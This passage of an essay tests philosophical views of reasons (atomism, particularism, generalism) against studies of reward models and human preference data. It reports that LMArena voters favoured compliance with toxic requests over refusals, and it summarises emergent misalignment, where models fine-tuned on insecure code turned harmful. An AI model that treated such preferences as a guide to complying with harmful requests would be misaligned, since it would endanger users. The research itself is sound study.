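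That reply may successfully defend Ridge's account of meaning, but a reward model still has to identify the standard from the prompt. A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter might ask for a good next move because he wants to lose convincingly. If he doesn't say so, even a perfect judge of chess will favour the wrong reply. Ridge's account also allows every domain to have a different standard, so it gives generalists one meaning for "good response" but not one set of principles for producing good responses.

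### Variation inside a domain

Particularists can object that giving each domain its own standard doesn't remove the variation in what makes a response good, because they expect exceptions within domains as well as between them. In medicine, survival statistics usually improve a reply to someone choosing between treatments, but they make it worse if the person has said they don't want to know the odds. In mathematics, skipping routine steps improves a proof for specialists but makes it worse for beginners.

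Someone who believes in separate standards can accept these examples, because a standard need not be a list of features with fixed weights. In Ridge's chess example, the fact that an opponent could attack your queen and king along the same line is a reason to move the queen. Losing a queen usually counts against a move, but sometimes giving it up forces checkmate. One unchanging standard, how likely a move is to lead to victory, explains why players usually protect the queen but occasionally sacrifice it.

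Few domains have an aim as clear as checkmate. The aim of medical replies might be to help patients make decisions they can live with, which explains why statistics help one patient and upset another. But two doctors could accept that aim and still disagree about what to tell a frightened patient who hasn't said whether she wants the figures. Creating separate domains for patients who want statistics and patients who don't wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because someone would still have to decide which kind of patient she was.

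## Do features of a response keep their force across contexts?

Atomists expect a genuine reason to count in the same direction in every context, while the other three views allow its direction to change. Preference data can't settle this directly, because they record choices but not the reasons for them. But they do show whether people who choose jokes in one setting also choose them in another.

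### Finding features without picking them first

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds features of responses automatically, so it can reveal preferences that nobody suspected. The method first converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. If the first reply about the cat is a joke and the second is plain, a humour feature might have the value +2. It would be −2 if the replies were swapped and 0 if neither contained a joke.

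The features have no names at this point, so Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs of responses with large values of a feature, and it writes a short description such as "uses emojis". A language model then marks which response fits the description better in each of 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate with the feature's values.

The last step is a regression that estimates how each feature affects the choice between responses y1 and y2:

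P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The researchers include length because people often prefer longer replies, and that effect might otherwise be attributed to a feature such as "gives examples". They convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more likely a response is to win when it has more of the feature than the other response, with length held constant.

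The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. LMArena collects votes from users of a website that compares chatbots, and the Reddit data are comments with their upvotes. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators hold conversations about values with language models. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture is training data for an open language model. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their results apply only to more subjective conversations.

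The features predict people's choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. But they achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in LMArena and only 30% in HH-RLHF, where the list of features left out most of what the reward model had learned.

### Features that reverse between datasets

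Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so a feature from one doesn't correspond exactly to a feature from another. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general features. They took 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset and had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of each feature. They then ran the same regression.

A flippant joke instead of advice made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM informality lowered the win rate more than any other feature. Reddit users favoured responses that were critical and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

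The separate analyses of each dataset show how large such effects can be.

| Feature | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | Reddit | +3 |
| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| A definitive answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
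| Refusing the user's request | LMArena | −31 |
| Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34 |

Refusals are the clearest conflict. The researchers found that the strongest examples on LMArena were appropriate refusals of toxic requests, where voters overwhelmingly chose the reply that complied.

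PRISM also shows that whether a feature helps or hurts a response can depend on how much of it there is. Its annotators disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked it even more (−14 points) when a model wouldn't express any opinion on a controversial topic. They wanted engagement with some balance, and a single weight on opinionatedness can't represent that preference.

Two preferences were much more stable, as people in all the datasets tended to choose direct, relevant responses and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, direct and practical suggestions raised the win rate by 36 points, and writing in prose instead of lists lowered it by 48. Headings, lists and bold type added 19 points in LMArena. There were small exceptions, such as an estimated 5-point advantage in PRISM for responses without lists or steps. Dancy could describe directness and structure as default reasons,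 which usually count in a response's favour but don't have to.

### The penalty for mentioning sustainability

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and attributed this to replies that raised sustainability when users had asked about something else. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing reply recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another wanted help building a first website and was told to consider the environmental impact of being online. The annotators don't seem to have been hostile to the subject, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

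Irrelevance probably explains most of the penalty, but politics may also contribute. The size of the penalty varied with annotators' political views and country.

A reward model trained on these pairs could learn that mentioning sustainability is a fault, because the pairs include too few cases where the subject was welcome. It might then penalise responses that mention sustainability even when someone asks how to insulate a house or cut a factory's emissions. An atomist would say that the model had learned to penalise the topic when the actual fault was irrelevance, and a particularist would say that it had learned a reason from one case as a general rule. Both would want pairs in which the user had asked about sustainability.

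*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which sustainability was relevant. The 529 participants chose between products after reading recommendations with explanations. They found explanations that made sustainability prominent more usable, and the effects did not differ detectably between a routine purchase and a rare, high-stakes one. The results suggest that people have no general dislike of hearing about sustainability. However, they don't measure the same effect in a new context, because rating an explanation is a different task from choosing between two chatbot replies.

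LMArena's votes on refusals show that a preference learned from one set of prompts can make a reward model less accurate on others. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the test's other subjects.

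### What a single weight can hide

Movva and colleagues warn that preferences may cancel out when developers mix conflicting datasets. Suppose every pair contains a joke and a plain reply that is otherwise just as good, with half the pairs from banter and half from condolences. Being a joke adds 0.5 to a reply's log-odds of winning (the number inside the sigmoid) in banter and subtracts 0.5 in condolences. The joke therefore wins about 62% of the time in banter and 38% in condolences, or 50% overall.

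A model with one fixed weight for humour fits a weight of zero and predicts 50% for every pair. A model that takes context as an input gives the joke a 62% chance in banter and the plain reply a 62% chance in condolences, so it picks the preferred reply 62% of the time. Someone who looked only at the fixed weight would conclude that people don't care about humour, even though it affects the odds in every pair.

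If most of the pairs came from banter, the fixed weight on jokes would also favour a joke in condolences, just as the fixed weight on confidence misranked the wrong medical answers.

If the effects of features often reversed between prompts within a dataset, a model should perform better when given the prompt. Movva and colleagues tested this by letting the effects of a response's embedding vary with the prompt. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, average performance rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, although in HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. In the example with equal numbers of jokes in banter and condolences, performance would rise from 0.50 to 0.62.

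So complete reversals may be uncommon within these datasets. But a response often reveals what the prompt was, so a model that sees only responses can already use the context. For example, a reply might begin "I'm so sorry about your father." The researchers also suggest this explanation, citing a reply about a trip to Rome for under $1,000. The test was also fairly crude, and they think methods that learn a separate weight for each kind of prompt might find more.

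### Separating general effects from local ones

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, estimate general and domain-specific effects together. Five of their eight domains come from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations. The others are software questions from Stack Overflow, a safety dataset, and UltraFeedback, a general dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4. The researchers explain twelve mechanisms for choosing a response. One is the preferences recorded in the datasets, which they call human preferences. Two are reward models, and nine are language models prompted to act as judges in various ways.

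A language model first proposes concepts that might explain the choices, such as clarity or depth of knowledge. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 624 concepts, of which 75 had come up in at least four domains and counted as shared. The language model then marks which response in each pair fits each concept better. In domain d, the weights on the concepts are

β_d = b + s_d

where b is the same in every domain and s_d is that domain's adjustment. If clarity had a general weight of 0.4 and an adjustment of −0.1 for recipes, its weight for recipes would be 0.3. An adjustment of −0.6 would make clarity count against a recipe. Training penalises non-zero values in both parts and rewards b for predicting well on its own.

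The full model predicted human preferences correctly 65.5% of the time. A simpler model, which used only shared concepts with the same weights everywhere, was correct 62.3% of the time. Since guessing is right half the time, the simpler model achieved about four-fifths of the full model's improvement over chance. Averaged over all twelve mechanisms, the difference was smaller, with the full model at 78.4% and the simpler one at 77.7%. For human preferences, local effects raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.8% in software and from 60.7% to 67.1% in book and film recommendations, but didn't improve it in law.

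These results suggest that general effects account for most of the model's predictive power, but they are weaker evidence on whether reasons vary across domains. The full model includes concepts that exist in only a few domains, such as recipe modification. Adding one can improve predictions without any feature changing its force, and atomists have no objection to reasons that seldom come up. The division between general and local effects also depends on how heavily training penalises each. With one setting, the model of human preferences had 18 non-zero general weights and an average of 27 local ones per domain. With a much heavier penalty on local weights, it had 26 general weights and no local ones. Calderon and colleagues report that the most important concepts stay roughly the same when such settings change.

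They discuss which concepts matter more or less in each domain, and name none that changes sign. They told the language model to begin each description with "A good response" or "A bad response", and many of the shared concepts, such as helpfulness, clarity and relevance, are already terms of praise, so reversals would be surprising. By contrast, Movva and colleagues' instructions for naming features ruled out "is helpful" as not concrete enough.

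The two studies therefore describe responses at different levels. Movva and colleagues found that concrete features such as jokes and slang often reverse direction, while Calderon and colleagues got good results with general weights on more evaluative concepts. McNaughton and Rawling would expect this, since they hold that thick features count in the same direction across contexts even if descriptive ones don't. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because the studies also used different data and methods.

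A study can also report only general patterns because it discarded the specific ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists 15 "global mechanisms" of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including a preference for concrete examples and evidence. But a language model had first filtered out patterns specific to a task or domain. The list describes what the reward model's preferences have in common, and can't show how much of its judgement was general.

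### From preferences to reasons

The datasets in which jokes help differ from the others in much more than context. On Reddit, anyone who reads the thread can upvote a reply. A one-liner about someone's flooded kitchen might entertain hundreds of readers without helping the person who posted about it. If only that person judged the replies, they might prefer a serious one, and the apparent reversal between Reddit and HH-RLHF would then disappear.

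The way researchers collect responses matters too. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses expressing diverse values. These differed mostly in content, which may be why advice about sustainability turned up in replies about evening wear.

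People also disagree within a dataset. Community Alignment's annotators prefer lists to prose by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer prose. A dataset with more such people could show the opposite overall preference even if the context were the same. A better test of the effect of context would have the same people judge the same jokes as replies to several kinds of prompt.

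Even then, a reversal would not refute atomism. If the earlier fixed weights for funniness and hurt were correct, a researcher who measured funniness but not hurt would still find that funniness helped in banter and harmed in condolences. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them, and add that a reward model can learn a correlate just as easily as a cause.

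Even if a feature has the same effect across contexts, the reasons for it may differ. People may like lists in recipes because lists help them keep their place while cooking, and in answers about history because lists are quick to skim. A reward model that had learned only to score lists higher might do well in both contexts but wrongly favor bullet points in a condolence message.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether their concepts influence choices. For each judging model, they took the four concepts with the largest weights in a domain and told another language model to consider them while writing. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer and Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge, these responses won 86% of comparisons with ordinary ones, counting ties as half a win. Responses written using four random concepts won 65%. For one of the reward models, the figures were 55% and 44%. This is stronger evidence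 than a correlation, but the four concepts were tested together, and the results don't show whether any of them would have the opposite effect in another domain.

A preference may not have a good reason behind it. In Calderon and colleagues' analysis, accuracy and factuality were among the most important concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight in the human preferences, which favoured clarity, authority and confidence. The researchers suggest that readers without expertise reward answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't check them. Few people would conclude that accuracy is not a merit in legal advice. Similarly, Movva and colleagues describe the LMArena votes for toxic replies as misaligned, which assumes a standard that the voters got wrong. If choices can be mistaken in this way, two groups may choose differently because they make different mistakes.

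### Whether a deeper feature stays constant

Generalists can accept all of these reversals and reply that the researchers measured features that were too superficial. Perhaps people want a response that suits its audience. That one constant preference would favor slang in a Reddit thread and count against it in a discussion of abortion. On this view, the advice about sustainable evening wear lost because it didn't fit what the user wanted, and it would win if it did.

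The reply is plausible, but it could be circular. If the only evidence that a joke suited its audience is that the audience chose it, then suitability will fit every choice without explaining why it was made. Someone who doesn't know which response was chosen has to be able to measure suitability.

This is possible in simple cases. Let m be +1 if the writer is playful and −1 if the writer is grieving, and let t be 1 for a joke and 0 for a plain reply. Define the reply's fit as m × t. A single fixed weight of 0.5 on fit adds 0.5 to the joke's log-odds in banter and subtracts 0.5 in condolences. It therefore predicts the winner 62% of the time, as the model that saw the context did. One person could judge the writer's mood from the prompt and another could identify the jokes, without either seeing a vote. As with the two principles about promises, atomists and holistic generalists would describe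 this rule differently but predict the same votes.

This definition fails for the comedian's daughter who can't bear any more solemn messages. Because she is grieving, a funny story about her father has a fit of −1, yet it may be the best reply she gets. The generalist can add a third variable for what the writer has asked for. This change is reasonable if it also improves predictions for people who weren't considered when it was made, but a particularist will expect another exception soon.

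People also struggle to agree about deeper features. Calderon and colleagues had six people mark which of two responses better matched concepts from their list. Their agreement averaged 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this fair for such a subjective task, and their language model matched the majority slightly better, at 0.33. If careful readers often disagree about which response is clearer or more engaging, they will probably also disagree about which one suits a stranger.

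Another problem is that a language model used to mark the concepts may give higher marks to whichever response it prefers. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Pro, and its marks predicted its own verdicts better than anyone else's, at 84% to 85%, compared with 65.5% for human preferences. This doesn't prove such a bias, because human choices are noisier and the researchers left out pairs on which a judging model contradicted itself. The marks also predicted other language models' verdicts well, at 78% to 83%. Still, a judge who has read both responses has probably formed an opinion about which is better, even without seeing the votes.

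A stricter test would separate the two judgements. One group of people would read only the prompts and write down what the asker seems to want, including whether a joke would be welcome. A second group would describe the responses without seeing the prompts. The researchers would calculate fit from the two sets of notes by a rule fixed in advance, then test whether it predicts votes in a dataset they had not used to write the rule. If fit had a similar positive weight on Reddit, in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, generalists would have good evidence that a constant feature underlies the reversals. If fit predicted votes only when the second group had also read the prompts, the particularists' suspicion that fit can't be judged apart from the whole case would look much more plausible.

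## Does judgement learned in one domain carry over to others?

Some features, such as humour, make a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. A reward model could still judge well in a new domain if it relied on features that have the same effect across domains, or if it had learned how context changes the effect of the others. Researchers can test this without identifying the features, by training a reward model in one domain and measuring how often it picks the better response in another.

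### From a mathematics board to general conversation

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from WorldPM, a family of reward models that Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained on upvotes and downvotes from public question-and-answer forums. The researchers paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as better.

They first took 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter language model on each set. One of the forums, Stack Exchange, has more than 170 boards on different subjects, so they also trained one model on just its mathematics board and another on just its programming board. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly on five tests, where guessing would get 50%.

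| Training data | LMArena votes | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Programming board only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

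RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the main judge. RewardBench and RM-Bench both mix chat, reasoning and safety. A model trained only on answers about mathematics predicted LMArena users' votes as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic".

The table also fits a narrower conclusion, that the models may have learned what one community values, whatever the subject. Switching the training data from all of Stack Exchange to its mathematics board changed no score by more than 2.5 points, while switching to Reddit lowered every score, by as much as 17 points. Stack Exchange's boards differ in subject but share strict moderation and, presumably, a habit of voting for answers that solve the problem. Votes on Reddit and Quora may also be less reliable. When the researchers discarded pairs that contradicted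 an existing reward model's scores, the model trained on Quora improved on every test, but the one trained on Stack Exchange improved noticeably only on checkable answers.

The checkable answers and RM-Bench both include mathematics problems, so some of the mathematics board's success isn't transfer. The comparison also lacks a baseline for how well the language model judges without training on any votes. The Reddit results are a rough substitute. After training on Reddit, the same language model scored only 55% on LMArena votes and 60% on RMB, so Stack Exchange's higher scores probably don't come from the language model alone.

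### What improved with more data

The researchers then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured the training penalty (lower is better) on twelve test sets of three kinds.

The first kind of test contained flawed responses, such as a well-written reply with an inserted factual error or one that did not stay on the question. At every model size, the penalty fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut it by roughly the same percentage. The second kind had checkable answers in mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction following. The smallest model did not improve on any of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them.

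The third kind recorded which response LMArena's users, trained annotators or GPT-4 judged better. On this kind, the penalty soon levelled off or rose, whatever the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason. Early in training, the model judged 82% of the forum pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising, so the model was learning to rely less on length. But many voters favour long, heavily formatted replies, and a model that stops favouring such replies will agree with those voters less often, even if it judges content better than before.

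Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion model outperformed the 7-billion one on LMArena votes. They also used the reward models to choose among 256 replies from another language model, and had AI judges score the chosen replies on two benchmarks. Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, and scores there kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, and the largest model did best there after 600,000 pairs.

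Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Adjusting for it made almost no difference to the trained annotators' verdicts, yet WorldPM didn't get better at predicting them either. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the annotators disagree in other, unmeasured ways.

WorldPM was more useful as a starting point for further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 annotated pairs, starting from WorldPM instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy from 61% to 69% on RM-Bench's code questions, but only from 64.8% to 66.7% on LMArena votes. Like the earlier experiments by Askell and colleagues, this shows that general preference data speeds up later learning, though the gain was again larger where an answer could be objectively wrong.

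### Writing without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the part of judgement that WorldPM had failed to improve. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising and scripts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed any that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

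Four standard reward models, which output a score without any explanation, averaged 52.7%, and fourteen language models prompted to act as judges averaged 53.9%. Both averages are close to what guessing would produce.

The researchers also meant to remove differences in length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. This makes the failure more surprising, because even simply favouring longer texts should have raised the models' scores. Two quite different reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. Correcting it wouldn't change the conclusion, because a ten-point change to one of the eight averages would move the overall figure by little more than one point.

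Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before a verdict, did better but not consistently. One of the three, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, which brought the average across both languages to about 65%. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning. But language models with extended reasoning judged no better than those without it, so the successful model's training may have mattered more.

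Results also varied widely by genre. One reward model designed for mathematics scored 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on Chinese role-playing. The researchers take such differences as evidence that models rely on habits specific to each genre instead of a general sense of good writing. But the genres are small. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only eleven pairs. The 18% would then be two correct choices out of eleven, and a model guessing at random would often score 15 points above or below 50%.

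The results for English scripts are harder to put down to chance. Thirteen of the fourteen language models scored below 50%, and three scored just 17%. Judges that couldn't tell good scripts from bad ones would score around 50%, so these judges seem to have favoured something the annotators disliked. A few unusual pairs could still explain the low scores, since every judge saw the same 23 or so.

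Another possible cause is that the annotators and the language models had different instructions. The annotators' guidelines for scripts covered believable dialogue, stage directions, sound effects and props, while the language models' prompt covered only creativity, style and emotional resonance. If the annotators followed their guidelines, the language models were using one general standard to predict verdicts based on a standard specific to scripts.

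### Training on stories

Poor results on creative writing could mean that scores can't capture literary taste. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LitBench* by training reward models on readers' votes from a Reddit community where people write stories in response to prompts. They kept only stories with at least ten votes and discarded pairs of stories with close vote totals. To avoid rewarding stories for having been online longer, they required the winner to be the newer story. They also balanced the data so that the shorter story won about as often as the longer one.

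After training on 43,827 pairs, the best standard reward model predicted the more popular of two new stories 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest judge without this training. So a model that outputs a single score can learn a good deal about readers' taste if its training data reflect that taste. Careful selection of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A small model trained on about a million less carefully filtered pairs reached only 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

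Generative reward models also reached about 78% accuracy when they gave only a verdict. When Fein and colleagues trained them to write out their reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. This conflicts with Ying and colleagues' suggestion that judging writing requires reasoning, although the two teams used different models and kinds of text.

Fein and colleagues trained and tested on stories from the same community, so the 78% measures learning within a domain. In a second experiment, which came closer to testing transfer, they had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 people to compare the stories that their reward model ranked highest and lowest. People preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time, which is a weak result for stories ranked first and last of 64. Both the kind of author and the population of readers differed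 from those in the training data, and either change could have reduced the agreement.

These story-trained models still need to be tested on condolences, medical advice or proofs. If taste in stories is part of a broader sense of quality, they should do better on these tasks than the language models they started from.

### One kind of helpfulness to another

Transfer can also fail between datasets that supposedly measure the same thing. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a small "teacher" model learns from the original preference labels in one dataset, then labels new pairs from that dataset to train a larger "student". The student is tested on other datasets in the same category, either helpfulness or harmlessness, with three datasets in each.

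They report three measures:

- **Source gain** is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset that trained them both.
- **Target gain** is the same difference on a dataset that neither has seen.
- **Net transfer** is the target gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source.

The third measure, net transfer, detects students that improve on other data by forgetting what they learned. For example, one student trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 9.95 points above its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data but 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3-Preference, for a net transfer of −5.72.

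The researchers' own method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those of the original language model. They hope this will preserve general features that narrow training would otherwise overwrite. One student trained this way, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, transferred well to one dataset and badly to another. The table compares its accuracy with that of its teacher and of a large model trained on the original labels.

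| Model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference | UltraFeedback | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small teacher | 75.7% | 67.4% | 59.4% |
| Large student with ANCHOR | 76.1% | 72.1% | 56.8% |
| Large model with original labels | 79.2% | 71.9% | 58.4% |

The student scored 4.69 points higher than its teacher on UltraFeedback but 2.61 points lower on Anthropic's data. The teacher's mistakes can't be the main reason for the lower score, because the large model trained on the original labels also did worse than the small teacher there. A large model trained on Anthropic's own labels scored 71.3% on Anthropic's data.

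Most transfers worked better. On average, a model trained on another dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points below one trained on the target dataset's own labels. Much of what the models learned therefore carried over to other datasets, at least within a category.

The datasets differ in too many ways to show what caused the remaining gap. Preferred replies average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3-Preference and 56 in Anthropic's data. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, while those in the other two datasets come from human annotators who were given different instructions. Different standards of helpfulness could explain the gap, but so could unfamiliar prompts or a learned preference for a certain length.

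### From chat to mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in language models trained with reward models. They wanted to separate the effect of the training prompts from the effect of the reward. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts in each run. In some runs, a simple program checked the final answers to mathematics problems. In others, a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

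| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved chat, but much less. Using a reward model instead of checked answers made little difference as long as the prompts stayed mathematical, though checked answers kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. A second AI judge gave lower chat scores but ranked the runs in a similar order.

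Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may "encode aspects of correctness and reasoning quality". But the model had already learned from a large collection of preferences, which may have included mathematics, so it wasn't necessarily judging an unfamiliar domain. The finding is therefore not enough to conclude that a general standard of quality includes correctness, but that correctness alone doesn't include everything people want from conversation.

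The training may also have drawn out abilities the language model already had. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its mathematics score to 76.4 and its code score to 83.5, while its chat scores kept rising with more prompts. The researchers found that most of the improvement in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors, not just from better formatting. A control run with random rewards would help show how much of the improvement depended on the reward model's judgement.

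### Bad code and bad behaviour

Training on a narrow task can also make a language model worse in general. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities, and the models then gave toxic and harmful responses to ordinary prompts unrelated to code. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

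One explanation is that these models represent many kinds of bad behaviour in a shared way, so training them to do one bad thing makes the others more likely. If this is right, it would be indirect evidence for a common standard. But these are language models that answer prompts, and a reward model built from one might not use the same representation to score responses.

In the experiment's two controls, secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational. The second control suggests that the models responded to the code's purpose as well as its content. An atomist could explain this by saying that the bad feature was harming an unsuspecting user, and a holist by saying that a security flaw is a fault in a product but a merit in a lesson about security.

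The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment*, suggests a different explanation. If fine-tuning weakens the earlier training that suppressed harmful behaviour, many kinds of bad behaviour could return together even if the model has no shared representation of badness.

### A common standard or an eye for mistakes

Most of the successful transfers involve responses that can be wrong. With more data, WorldPM got steadily better at detecting flaws, and its largest version also got better at recognising correct answers, but its predictions of people's opinions didn't improve. When Ying and colleagues removed obvious mistakes, standard reward models did little better than guessing. A reward model could therefore seem to have a general standard when it has only learned to spot errors.

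Suppose a reward model picks the better response 90% of the time when the worse one contains a mistake, and guesses when neither does. It would score 82% on a test where four-fifths of the pairs include a response with a mistake, 58% where one-fifth do, and 50% where none do. Someone who saw only the first score might think the model had excellent general judgement.

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, provide some evidence that the ability to recognise errors is general. They trained a classifier to predict whether a language model's answer was correct from the model's internal states as it worked on the problem. The classifier was almost perfect on primary-school mathematics and fairly good on programming, and they report that such classifiers generalise across domains even with little training data.

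But other skills may transfer besides the ability to spot mistakes. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes a generative reward model trained in three specialist domains and tested on chat. It scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for its base model and 58.1% for a version that learned all three domains together. On a harder test, choosing the best of several pieces of creative writing, the first model was right 52.3% of the time, 5.3 points more than the version with mixed training. These gains are small, and the chat test may have depended on spotting factual errors.

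A better experiment would have the same people judge pairs of responses in mathematics, medical advice, condolences and fiction. Researchers would divide the pairs in each domain into those with a mistake and those without, and match them for length. They would train a separate reward model on each domain, starting from the same language model, and test each one on all four domains. As a baseline, they would train further models on shuffled verdicts. If a model trained on error-free condolences could also pick the better error-free story, it would have learned something about quality beyond how to spot mistakes.

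For now, each of the philosophical positions can explain why the ability to spot errors transfers better than taste. Ross's followers can say that a model can learn in one domain that falsehood counts against a response and apply that in others, but can't carry over how heavily to weigh it against beauty, warmth and wit. Those who believe in separate standards can say that proofs, tax advice and code all require accuracy, so their standards overlap more with one another than with the standard for poems. How good this second explanation is depends on how well it predicts, before anyone runs the experiment, which standards will overlap. It isn't obvious, for example, that judgements of mathematical answers should predict which chatbot reply LMArena's users will prefer.

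Holistic generalists would point out that mistakes don't always make a response worse. A detective story may need a narrator who gets the facts wrong, and a model trained on Stack Exchange would have had little chance to learn that exception. Holistic generalists would expect one model to handle both the rule and the exception if its training data included enough stories and factual questions. LitBench trained its models only on stories, so its results can't show whether this works.

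Particularists would also want more varied training data. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by retraining a model on the programming board with extra questions on uncommon topics, and no test score changed by more than 1.5 points. But the extra questions called for the same standard, since a question about an obscure programming language needs a correct answer as much as one about a popular language. Particularists would instead want cases such as the detective story, where a correct narrator would spoil the plot.

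## Can the standard of a good response be written down?

A reward model trained on Stack Exchange may never learn that a detective story can have a narrator who gets the facts wrong, but a developer could include this in a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a response. If one usable rubric could cover every kind of response, the standard would be codifiable, and developers wouldn't have to rely on a network learning it from examples. McDowell thought that no set of rules could codify kindness. Researchers have recently tested how well written criteria capture what makes a response good in medicine, mathematics, fiction and other domains.

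### Scoring a reply with a checklist

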